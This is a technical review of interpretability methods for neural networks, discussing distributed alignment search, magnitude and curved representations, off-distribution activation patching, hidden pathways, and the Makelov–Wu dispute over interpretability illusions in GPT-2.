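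DAS uses a rotation, which keeps the subspaces perpendicular, so it can fail when variables have separate directions that are not perpendicular. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, met this problem in GRUs trained to output as many symbols as they had read. When input and output used the same symbol, ordinary DAS scored fairly low for every algorithm they tried, including 58.1% for one they had designed to match the states they observed. Replacing the rotation with a general invertible linear map raised the accuracy above 95% for an algorithm with one counter that goes up and then down, but also for a rival algorithm with two counters that only go up. The difference between the two counters gives the single counter, so a flexible enough map can recover either description. Grant and colleagues did not conclude that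 these networks have a distinct count variable.

Non-perpendicular subspaces are unlikely to explain the results for the repeat networks of size 64, because a linear probe doesn't need perpendicular directions and still recovered almost no sequences. In the toy code, a general linear map couldn't help at all, since the code has only one dimension and the map can only stretch or flip it.

A shortage of dimensions can't fully explain the magnitude code. A separate direction for each combination of symbol and position would require 30 × 9 = 270 directions, while a magnitude code needs 30. This favours the magnitude code in small networks, as Csordás and colleagues argue. But a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences from networks of size 64 without feedback, so 64 dimensions are enough for a mostly linear code. The magnitude code probably depends on both a small state and a decoder that can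 remove symbols in order.

### What the magnitude-based edit shows

The symbol vectors in the magnitude-based edit come from a table that the researchers trained, not from a source run or the network's own input embeddings. The edit therefore tests whether researchers can find vectors that produce the right output, while an ordinary interchange intervention tests whether the network's own activations can play the proposed role.

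Csordás and colleagues show that their edit is equivalent to an interchange intervention in a nonlinear feature space, where each position's feature is the learned vector of its symbol. The equivalence holds because a symbol has the same vector in every sequence. The source run therefore contributes only the identity of its symbol. They acknowledge that this differs from a linear interchange, which takes its value directly from the source state.

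The edit is still restricted to 30 symbol vectors and four vectors for the scale. At size 64, that is 34 × 64 = 2,176 numbers, compared with 270 × 64 = 17,280 for a separate vector for every symbol at every position. The edit's 87% accuracy under this restriction is good evidence that the state has a regular additive structure, but weaker evidence that the networks build the state from those particular vectors.

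It is also only weak evidence that a symbol keeps its direction from one position to the next, because the entries of the state can decay at different rates. For example, if the first entry of a symbol vector (1, 1) is multiplied by 0.5 at each position and the second by 0.9, the symbol contributes (0.5, 0.9) at position 1 and about (0.06, 0.66) at position 4. Between those positions, the contribution shrinks and turns by about 24°.

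This flexibility helps to explain why the edit works on large networks, where each position has its own subspace. At size 1,024, the edit scored 0.94 in networks where swapping those subspaces scored 1.00. Networks without feedback are a stronger case, because the edit scored 0.98 at that size even though Csordás and colleagues argue that these networks can't use the magnitude code, since they never receive the symbols they need to subtract. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mixture of fast and slow decay across entries can imitate sharply closing gates. Someone who ran only the edit might wrongly conclude that these networks use the magnitude code.

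Several results together therefore support a magnitude code at size 64. The gates close gradually, swapping subspaces fails where a control succeeds, and the probes recover the sequence only with feedback. The edit also distinguishes the two kinds of network at this size, scoring 0.87 with feedback and 0.41 without it.

### When the direction also turns

A later study suggests that magnitude alone doesn't fully explain how a network trained on real words encodes position. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) examined an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, that repeats English words given as phonemes (units of sound). They found that each new phoneme changed the network's state less at later positions, as in a magnitude code. But the changes for a given phoneme pointed in less similar directions the further apart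 its positions were, whereas a pure magnitude code would keep the directions the same.

Momeni and colleagues then compared edits that replace one phoneme, such as turning "ant" into "ast". One edit used the scaling function of Csordás and colleagues. Another combined a steady decay with a rotation whose angle grows with position, a pattern they call a spiral code. The edit with rotation was more accurate than the first, despite having fewer scaling parameters, and more accurate than a version of DAS with a subspace for each position. The edits failed more often when they would have produced a sound sequence that English doesn't allow, so the state also reflects which sequences are likely, an effect that can't be detected with random symbols.

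The spiral code makes the missed function harder to recognise. A researcher who knew about magnitude codes but tested only a fixed direction with a changing scale would partly succeed, and might attribute the remaining errors to noise.

### Evidence from transformers and state-space models

Csordás and colleagues expected similar codes in other gated networks and thought they could arise in transformers and state-space models, but tested neither. State-space models, like GRUs, carry information forward in a recurrent state of fixed size, so they are the more natural place to look. Published evidence is scarce. Lee and colleagues' survey of the linear representation hypothesis lists this kind of code only for a GRU, and its transformer counterexamples are mostly circles and spirals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes the result to "reduced-scale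 LLMs" as well, but the original experiments used only GRUs.

Related studies don't test for such a code directly. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that disturbing a vector's direction and disturbing its length harm different abilities in transformers, but this concerns the length of the whole vector, not several variables at different scales within it. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, used causal interventions to find where networks, including state-space models, associate keys with values. Finding the location doesn't establish the scale at which the networks store the keys and values.

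Transformers have less need for such a code, since attention can look up an earlier position directly. Peeling also suits a sequence that the network reads back in order, and doesn't give access to an arbitrary position. But Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models have to fit many features into a fairly small residual stream. Layer normalization wouldn't prevent a magnitude code, because it rescales the whole vector and so preserves the ratio between the scales within the sum. The subtracting probe also worked with layer normalization on its classifier's input.

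A failed linear search is also harder to interpret in a transformer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied how Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, handles the carry in addition. Linear probes could read the carry from the activations. Yet when DAS was used to swap the carry between matched problems, the model gave the predicted answer in only one of 64 cases after supervised fine-tuning and eight of 64 after the full post-training. Dalton suggests that the code may be nonlinear, the search may have been poor or in the wrong location, or the model may not use a carry in the assumed form.

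Dalton also copied the complete activations of eight tokens at one layer, and this never produced the predicted answer. A complete copy carries over any code at that site, linear or not, so a nonlinear code there can't by itself explain the failure. The model may store the carry elsewhere or spread it over several sites, or the copy may have moved other information that disrupted the answer. In the repeat networks, the hidden state had to contain the symbols, so DAS must have failed because of the form of the code or the search. In Dalton's experiment, the model may not use the carry at the patched site, so the null result doesn't show that the intervention missed a function.

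## Patching part of a curved representation

A curved representation encodes one quantity along several directions, so patching only some of them combines coordinates from two different values of that quantity. The resulting activation can be off-distribution, meaning that no input produces it. On the 24-hour clock described earlier, midnight is at (1, 0) and 6 a.m. is at (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from midnight into a run on 6 a.m. gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as far from the centre as any real time. Copying the second coordinate instead gives (0, 0), the centre itself, which is equally far from every time.

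*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the √2 case to show that a patch can leave the natural range even when natural activations fill the whole disc and not just its edge. The effect of such a point depends on how later layers decode it. A decoder that uses only the angle interprets (1, 1) as 3 a.m., a time that was in neither input, while one that also uses the distance from the centre might treat the point as stronger evidence than any real input provides. Gurnee and colleagues likewise describe the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku as using both, where the nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate and the length of the projected activation gives its confidence.

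Grant and colleagues also prove that a set of activations is closed under coordinate patching, meaning that no patch can leave the set, only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. We can build any such combination by starting with an activation that has the desired first value and copying in each remaining value from another activation in the set. If no patch leaves the set, the finished combination must be in it. Among convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are closed in this way. Rotating the axes, as DAS does, can therefore help with a tilted box but not with a circle, which has the same shape from every angle.

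A patch can stay on-distribution and still lead to a wrong attribution. In the sign code, the four inputs cover every combination of x and y, so patching either coordinate always gives an activation that some input produces. But patching x can still mislead a researcher about B. Sharing and divergence from the natural distribution are separate sources of error, and either can occur without the other.

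### How far common interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between a model's average activations under two conditions. The sparse autoencoder intervention replaces an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the first two methods and a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama for Boundless DAS.

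Grant and colleagues mainly measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match another set. For all three methods, the distance between intervened and natural activations exceeded the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because the divergence may not affect the conclusions drawn from them.

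Some interventions seem to diverge much less, but a high cosine similarity to the original activation can be weak evidence that an intervened activation is natural. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3 left activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and 0.91–1.10 times their length. However, 95% of pairs of activations from different trials had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997, so the measure barely distinguishes one input from another at that site.

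### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't change behaviour. The simplest case is a vector v that the next weight matrix W maps to zero, since W(h + v) = Wh. Another case is a direction along which only the sign of the value affects later layers. Suppose the value is about 1 for small numbers and about 5 for large ones. Copying the 1 into a run on a large number creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign stays positive and the output doesn't change.

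A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the researcher isn't measuring. A hidden pathway is a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. An intervention can activate one through dormant directions, which can affect the output but don't vary over normal inputs. Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. A vector that the weight matrix W maps to zero is harmless to a claim about the whole matrix multiplication, but can invalidate a claim about what a single weight contributes.

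Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a network that has four inputs and three hidden neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the mean for class A minus the mean for class B is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds δ to the class-B activations to turn them into class A.

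| Activation | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

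The patch works on both B1 and B2, but on B1 the positive sum comes entirely from u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. Someone who checked only the output would conclude that the patch had engaged the network's normal mechanism for recognising class A.

Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if they move the patched activation to the nearest point between A1 and A2, and take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the nearest point is the average of A1 and A2, which the network doesn't assign to class A either. An average of natural activations can be unnatural, as the centre of the clock also shows. Moving B2 + δ to the nearest point removes its effect too, although that patch worked through u₁, a neuron that is active for A1.

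The same patch can change behaviour in contexts that the researcher hasn't tested. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the network and a context signal that supports it. A signal of 0.9 is too weak to produce C from any natural activation, but after the patch on B1, u₃ adds to the signal and the network outputs C. With a signal of 0.7, the patched network still outputs A, so a researcher who tested only that context would miss the problem.

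### Detecting and reducing pernicious divergence

One safeguard is to distrust patched activations that lie far from natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this safeguard by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary behaviour stayed the same. Switching them off after an intervention showed whether its success had depended on them.

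Liu and Chen then asked how well an activation's distance from its natural neighbours identified the successes that depended on a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two distance measures scored 0.21–0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The successes that depended on the planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often takes a larger one.

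Examining later layers worked better. The paper's own test restricts each later neuron to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. The test scored 0.82–1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It scored 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

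In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is good evidence that hidden pathways relying on out-of-range neurons are rare on these tasks, but weak evidence about pathways that rely on unusual combinations of normal values. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that worked through combinations, the same test caught at most 2.6% of the resulting successes. Patching part of a curve produces this kind of combination at the patched site. In the clock example, each coordinate of the point (1, 1) is within its normal range, but the combination is unusual.

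Grant and colleagues try to prevent divergence while DAS is learning its subspace. For each intervention, they find natural activations in which every variable has the value that it should have after the patch. The average of these is the counterfactual latent (CL) vector, c. They add a loss that encourages the patched activation ĥ to match c in position and direction:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½cos(ĥ, c)

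In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Another version applies the loss only to the subspaces holding the variables. On a synthetic task with ten classes arranged in a two-by-five grid, it reduced the earth mover's distance to 0.007, from 0.032 with ordinary DAS, while IIA rose slightly from 0.997 to 0.9988.

The benefit was clearer when they learned the subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another group with different spacing, where the CL loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the unfamiliar classes. This suggests that lower divergence helps a learned subspace generalize, at least in a small synthetic network.

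The method needs natural examples of the intended combination of values, so it has no target when the variables never take those values together. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that it reduces all divergence, harmless or not. Liu and Chen's results make this limitation more serious, because an activation can be close to natural ones and still use a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in the layers after the patch. Without the penalty, 98.5–100% of DAS successes on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small came mostly from planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their range. The penalty cut this share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The result is promising, but they tested the penalty only on GPT-2, and it works only if the pathway produces activity that the penalty can detect.

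### One embedding for comparison and identity

Patching a curved code as a whole may reduce the risk of divergence, but it can hide the different functions of the code's parts. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) gives an example from a small attention model trained to read a sequence of numbers between 1 and 1,000 and output the largest so far at each position. The model did this with over 99.9% accuracy.

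The model looks up a 128-dimensional embedding Eᵢ for each number i. Its single attention layer uses the embedding unchanged as query, key and value. The logit for each possible answer j is the dot product of the attention layer's output with a vector Uⱼ from an output table.

The model therefore uses each embedding both to compare numbers and to produce its output. When the current number is q, the dot product E_q·E_k determines how much attention an earlier number k receives. Once attention is concentrated on the maximum m, the dot products E_m·Uⱼ determine which number the model outputs.

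Hindupur and colleagues split each embedding into an order component along a unit vector p and a remainder perpendicular to it:

Eᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ

They chose p as the direction along which the embeddings vary most. It accounts for 70% of their variance, and the numbers lie along it in almost perfect order. The remainders have a curved arrangement. Since p is perpendicular to every remainder, the maximum's lead over another number k in the comparison splits into two terms:

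E_q·E_m − E_q·E_k = a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q·(r_m − r_k)

The order components decide the comparison whenever their term is positive and larger than the absolute value of the remainder term. This was true for about 99% of all combinations of q, m and k. Splitting the output vectors in the same way, as Uⱼ = bⱼp + sⱼ, gives the lead of the correct answer m over a wrong answer j:

E_m·U_m − E_m·Uⱼ = a_m(b_m − bⱼ) + r_m·(s_m − sⱼ)

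Here the remainder term decides the result for more than 99.9% of pairs.

The order component alone couldn't identify the number. If every embedding were a positive multiple of p, the logit of answer j would be aᵢ(p·Uⱼ), and the same j would have the highest logit whatever the input. The embedding therefore needs another component, but the numbers don't have to lie on a curve. Hindupur and colleagues show that the model could also compare and identify numbers on a straight line that misses the origin.

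To test the two parts separately, they patched one number's embedding with all or part of a larger number's. Suppose the patched number is 300, the source is 700, and the largest other number is 500, which appears later. If the order component controls comparison and the remainder controls identity, the patches should have the effects shown in the two middle columns.

| Copied from 700 | Predicted output before 500 arrives | Predicted output after 500 arrives | Order transfer measured | Identity transfer measured |
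|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 500 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Order component | 300 | 300 | 40% | under 1% |
| Remainder | 700 | 500 | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole embedding | 700 | 700 | nearly all | nearly all |

Order transfer is the share of positions after the 500 at which the output still comes from the patched number, whether the model outputs 300 or 700. Identity transfer is the share of positions before the 500 at which the model outputs 700.

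The order patch succeeded only 40% of the time, mostly because it often failed when the source and the later number were close. The patched number usually still received the highest attention score, but the model also attended to other numbers enough to change the output. The result was clearer in a second experiment, where Hindupur and colleagues replaced a number that should have become the maximum with a decoy slightly smaller than the previous maximum, then gave the decoy the original number's order component. The model output the decoy in 87% of cases, so the patch made the model treat the decoy as the maximum without changing which number the decoy represented.

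Patches along other directions transferred neither order nor identity. But these control patches were much smaller than the order patch (average sizes of 2.2 and 1.1, compared with 12.5), so they have the same weakness as the random control in the character-count ablation. The contrast between the order patch and the remainder patch is better evidence, because each has a large effect on one operation and almost none on the other.

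A researcher who patched only the whole embedding would not discover that the network uses one part of it to compare numbers and another to identify them. The patched run behaves as if the source number had been in the input, so a causal model with a single variable for "the number at this position" would predict the output almost perfectly. That model is correct but incomplete, because it assigns the whole embedding a single function.

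A linear probe would also give the wrong direction to patch. The probe predicted the number from its embedding with an R² of 0.981, but the probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.216 with p, an angle of about 78°. A fitted probe can use any direction that helps predict the number, including directions in the remainder that vary little and so need large weights. Only about 5% of the probe direction's squared length lies along p, so a patch along it would mostly change the remainder. By contrast, the difference between the average embeddings of large and small numbers had a cosine of 0.988 with p. The probe's accuracy shows that the embedding contains the number, but not which part of the embedding the model uses to compare it.

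### Whether an intervention has to follow the curve

The order patch creates an embedding that doesn't correspond to any number, but it tests the comparison in a way that patching the whole representation can't. This conflicts with the view that an intervention should keep activations on the curve. The best evidence for that view comes from steering, where a researcher moves an activation towards a target to change the model's behaviour.

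In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Probability passed through the days in order along the curve but jumped between nonconsecutive days on the straight line. Across tasks with days, months, letters and ages, following the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer on average to those the model gives without intervention.

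They also tested the relationship in reverse, by searching for activations that would move the output through its natural sequence. For days of the week, the paths they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly found that nonlinear steering outperformed linear steering, especially where the activations were most curved.

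These results are good reasons to follow the curve when moving a model through intermediate values. They are weaker evidence about patches that replace one value with another, because both of Wurgaft and colleagues' paths start and end at the same averages, so jumping directly to the endpoint doesn't require choosing between them. Gurnee and colleagues made such a jump in the character-count code. They subtracted the average activation for the current count and added the average for another. This changed the model's line breaks even when they restricted the change to the six-dimensional subspace that contains the curve.

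The case for intervening on separate parts also has support from a full-sized language model. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. Its activations place numbers on a curve, but patching along a single direction changed which number the model chose. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where each number has its own direction, v₁ or v₂, in a sum:

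x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, and f₁ and f₂ map each to a value along its direction. MLP neurons then compare the two values over limited ranges, and neurons in the following layer combine these comparisons into an overall answer. Patching v₁ and v₂ separately had nearly the same effect as patching the plane they span, which supports the claim that the two contributions add.

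Some of this study's directions come from DAS, so they could be shortcuts that the model doesn't normally use, although the evidence from the neurons and the attention head doesn't depend on DAS. The patches show that changing these directions is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the directions are necessary for producing it. The study doesn't test what the rest of the curve does, so the evidence that one part serves comparison while another serves identity still comes from the running-maximum model.

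The two positions are compatible if what an intervention has to preserve depends on the operation under study. The attention heads that detect the end of a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku rely on the curvature of the character-count code, so an intervention on that operation has to preserve the curvature. An intervention on a comparison that depends on only one direction doesn't have to preserve the rest of the curve. This seems to be the best reading of the current evidence. If so, researchers can't choose the right patch from the shape of the activations alone.

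The running-maximum model is also a very favourable case for separating the parts. It has one attention layer, no MLPs and no residual connection, and its embeddings must serve unchanged as queries, keys and values. Even there, the separation is imperfect for nearby numbers. The order components decide the comparison in 99% of combinations overall, but in only 45% when m and k differ by 1.

The separation also depends on how the model compares numbers. When Hindupur, Fel and Ba replaced the dot product in the attention layer with a distance-based score, the model still reached 96.3% accuracy, but its embeddings no longer had a dominant direction that ordered the numbers. The direction with the most variance accounted for only 2.7% of the total variance, and the numbers weren't in order along that direction.

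## Learned subspaces that connect unrelated directions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction that produces the right outputs when swapped. The swap computes the difference between the source and base activations along that direction, then moves the base activation by that amount along the same direction. A direction can therefore succeed by combining two unrelated parts, one that differs between the inputs and one that changes the output, even if the network never connects them.

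### A linear network with two working directions

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. The input x produces the hidden state h = x(1, 0, 1). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x, and only h₃ contributes to it. The unit h₁ is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The unit h₂ is a dormant direction, since it is 0 for every input but has a weight of 2 in the output.

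Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, with hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Patched direction | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum changes it as much as patching h₃ does. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch adds half of this difference, 2, to h₂. Because h₂ has a weight of 2 in the output, the output rises by 4.

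Patching along a unit vector at angle α to the disconnected direction transfers a share cos α · sin α of the difference to the dormant direction. This share reaches its maximum of one half at 45°. Makelov and colleagues conclude that a search for the strongest effect should weight the two directions equally.

### A direction in the IOI circuit's unused MLP

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads that signal the position of the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, and the Name Movers start in layer 9. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search this MLP's 3,072 hidden activations for one direction that encodes that position. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch would make the model prefer the repeated name.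 The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that didn't appear in training.

The MLP's output matrix turns the 3,072 hidden values into 768 numbers, so it must map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Any direction therefore splits exactly into a disconnected part, which the matrix maps to zero, and a perpendicular remainder. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also used DAS on the residual stream after layer 8, where they counted a component as disconnected if it didn't affect the queries of three Name Mover heads.

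| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Runs that give the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| Its remaining part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its remaining part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, worked almost as well without its disconnected part.

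Makelov and colleagues also compared the spread of activations along the two parts of the MLP direction. The two name orders were much easier to tell apart along the disconnected part, so the other part is close to dormant. The parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal lengths that the 45° result predicts. The patch also made the MLP write a strong position signal for the Name Movers, although the MLP's normal output hardly depends on name order.

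Evidence besides DAS also supports the residual-stream direction. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the separately calculated direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive. The S-Inhibition heads were also the only components whose output along the residual-stream direction differed between the two name orders. Everything that earlier layers compute at this position must pass through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there. Because signals can bypass an MLP layer, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces at bottlenecks like the residual stream.

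Misleading directions probably exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. Such an MLP receives the signal sent between the components as part of its input, and some trace of that signal usually survives in the dimensions that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. The matrix can also write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads. Neither fact depends on what the MLP has learned.

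To test this, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP with random weights. They took the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output and added it to the real MLP's output. The direction they found reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. Since random weights can't have learned to transmit name position, this is strong evidence that we can learn little about the layer's function from finding such a direction.

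### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a correct explanation can also fail the test of removing the disconnected part, because inputs can make activations vary along directions that later layers ignore. In the linear network, for example, half the squared length of the natural change (1, 0, 1) lies along the disconnected unit h₁.

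The main example is the true unit h₃. Removing its projection onto the directions that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test seems to reject the one unit that carries the signal.

However, this result depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues patch the line that the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length one.

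| Direction | Effect left, remainder at its own length | Effect left, remainder at length one |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 40% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make h₃ look even worse, but it restores the full effect. It does the same for the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. The network has only one output, so every remainder lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1). In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and remainders can point in many directions, so the test is more informative there than in the example both papers use to explain it.

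Even a large disconnected part isn't by itself evidence of an error. The stronger evidence in the IOI case is that the remaining part barely varies with name order and has little effect when patched alone.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the linear network computes its output in more than one way. The output is the sum of x along (1, 1, 0)/√2, −x along (−1, 1, 0)/√2, and x along h₃. Patching either the first or the third term changes the output to the source's value. On this reading, (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries a real copy of the input that the second direction normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the example allows this reading, because rotating the axes can give the misleading direction the role of h₃.

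They consider it unlikely for GPT-2 small. It would require almost every MLP between two communicating components to contain strong signals that cancel, although most MLPs seem to play no significant role in circuits like this one. The experiment with random weights also counts against it, because any cancelling copies there would be a by-product of linear algebra. But that experiment doesn't rule out cancellation in a trained layer. For example, the Negative Name Movers partly cancel the output of other heads in the same circuit.

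Another dispute is over how to measure success. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4.2% as finding nothing. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. This is a fair warning about the metric, but the model in this experiment was much more confident. Its average logit difference was about 3.3, so removing 46.7% of it would lower typical odds from about 27:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components carry the position signal, so three effects of this size together would change the answer.

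Wu and colleagues also warn that the spread of activations can't establish a causal role, since a neuron can correlate strongly with a concept yet have little effect on the output. That is true, but the argument about the MLP combines the spread with patches of each part, and it relies on this same kind of correlation without an effect.

Wu and colleagues raise a more serious objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS on pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Intervening on the learned directions often changed the answer, while intervening on their remaining parts or on the whole MLP had little effect. But Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues note that the causal model amounts to "return the source's answer", which many directions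 could satisfy. The experiment is good evidence that DAS can find such directions when it has very little data, but weak evidence about searches on large, varied datasets.

Researchers can change a fact in a model by adding a small correction to one MLP's output matrix, and this can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues help explain this by proving that for every patch along one direction in an MLP, there is an edit of this kind with the same effect at the patched token. A successful edit, like a successful patch, is therefore weak evidence of where a model stores a fact.

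In their own IOI experiments, Wu and colleagues obtained an IIA of about 70% for name position in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP. They conclude that the MLP's activations carry hardly any information about position. This content claim is too strong, because the disconnected part of the MLP direction distinguishes the two orders well. A low IIA is better evidence for the use claim that the model doesn't rely on the MLP to pass the position on, and the two teams agree on that claim.

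The remaining disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which still calls the effect an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the geometry of representations, while Makelov and colleagues regard at least some of them as misleading explanations. Both can be right, because the direction exists and changes the output when patched, but it would be wrong to infer that GPT-2 small uses this MLP to transmit name position. The dispute did not settle how to recognise such errors without treating every disconnected part as suspicious.

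### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) proposes a criterion that doesn't depend on disconnected directions. In the paper's view, using dimensions that later layers ignore isn't inherently a problem, but linking two directions that have no causal relation in the network is an error. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature, such as the subject's gender. A steering direction changes the output predictably when an intervention pushes the activation far enough along it, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. A parasite feature is a learned feature that uses a discriminative direction to control a steering direction.

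This generalizes the case that Makelov and colleagues described. The discriminative direction may be useful in other tasks, and the steering direction may be active on other normal inputs. For example, a model that handles English grammar needs both gender and number, but it shouldn't use a subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

The risk grows with the flexibility of the alignment map, the invertible function that re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates before the swap. For a linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the base activation to

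h_b + (rᵀ(h_s − h_b))w, where rᵀw = 1

The intervention measures the difference between source and base along r and adds it to the base along w. In ordinary DAS the map is a rotation, so r and w must be the same unit vector, but a general linear map allows them to differ. If u is the discriminative direction and s is a steering direction perpendicular to it, a general linear map allows r = u and w = u + λs for any λ. A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference along u to s, while this map transfers λ times the difference, which can be arbitrarily large.

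Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under fairly mild conditions. The network needs a discriminative direction and a steering direction that aren't parallel. Inputs in the same class must also be close enough together, relative to the distance between classes, for a single value of λ to work. That value must be large enough that a swap between classes changes the output, but small enough that a swap within a class does not.

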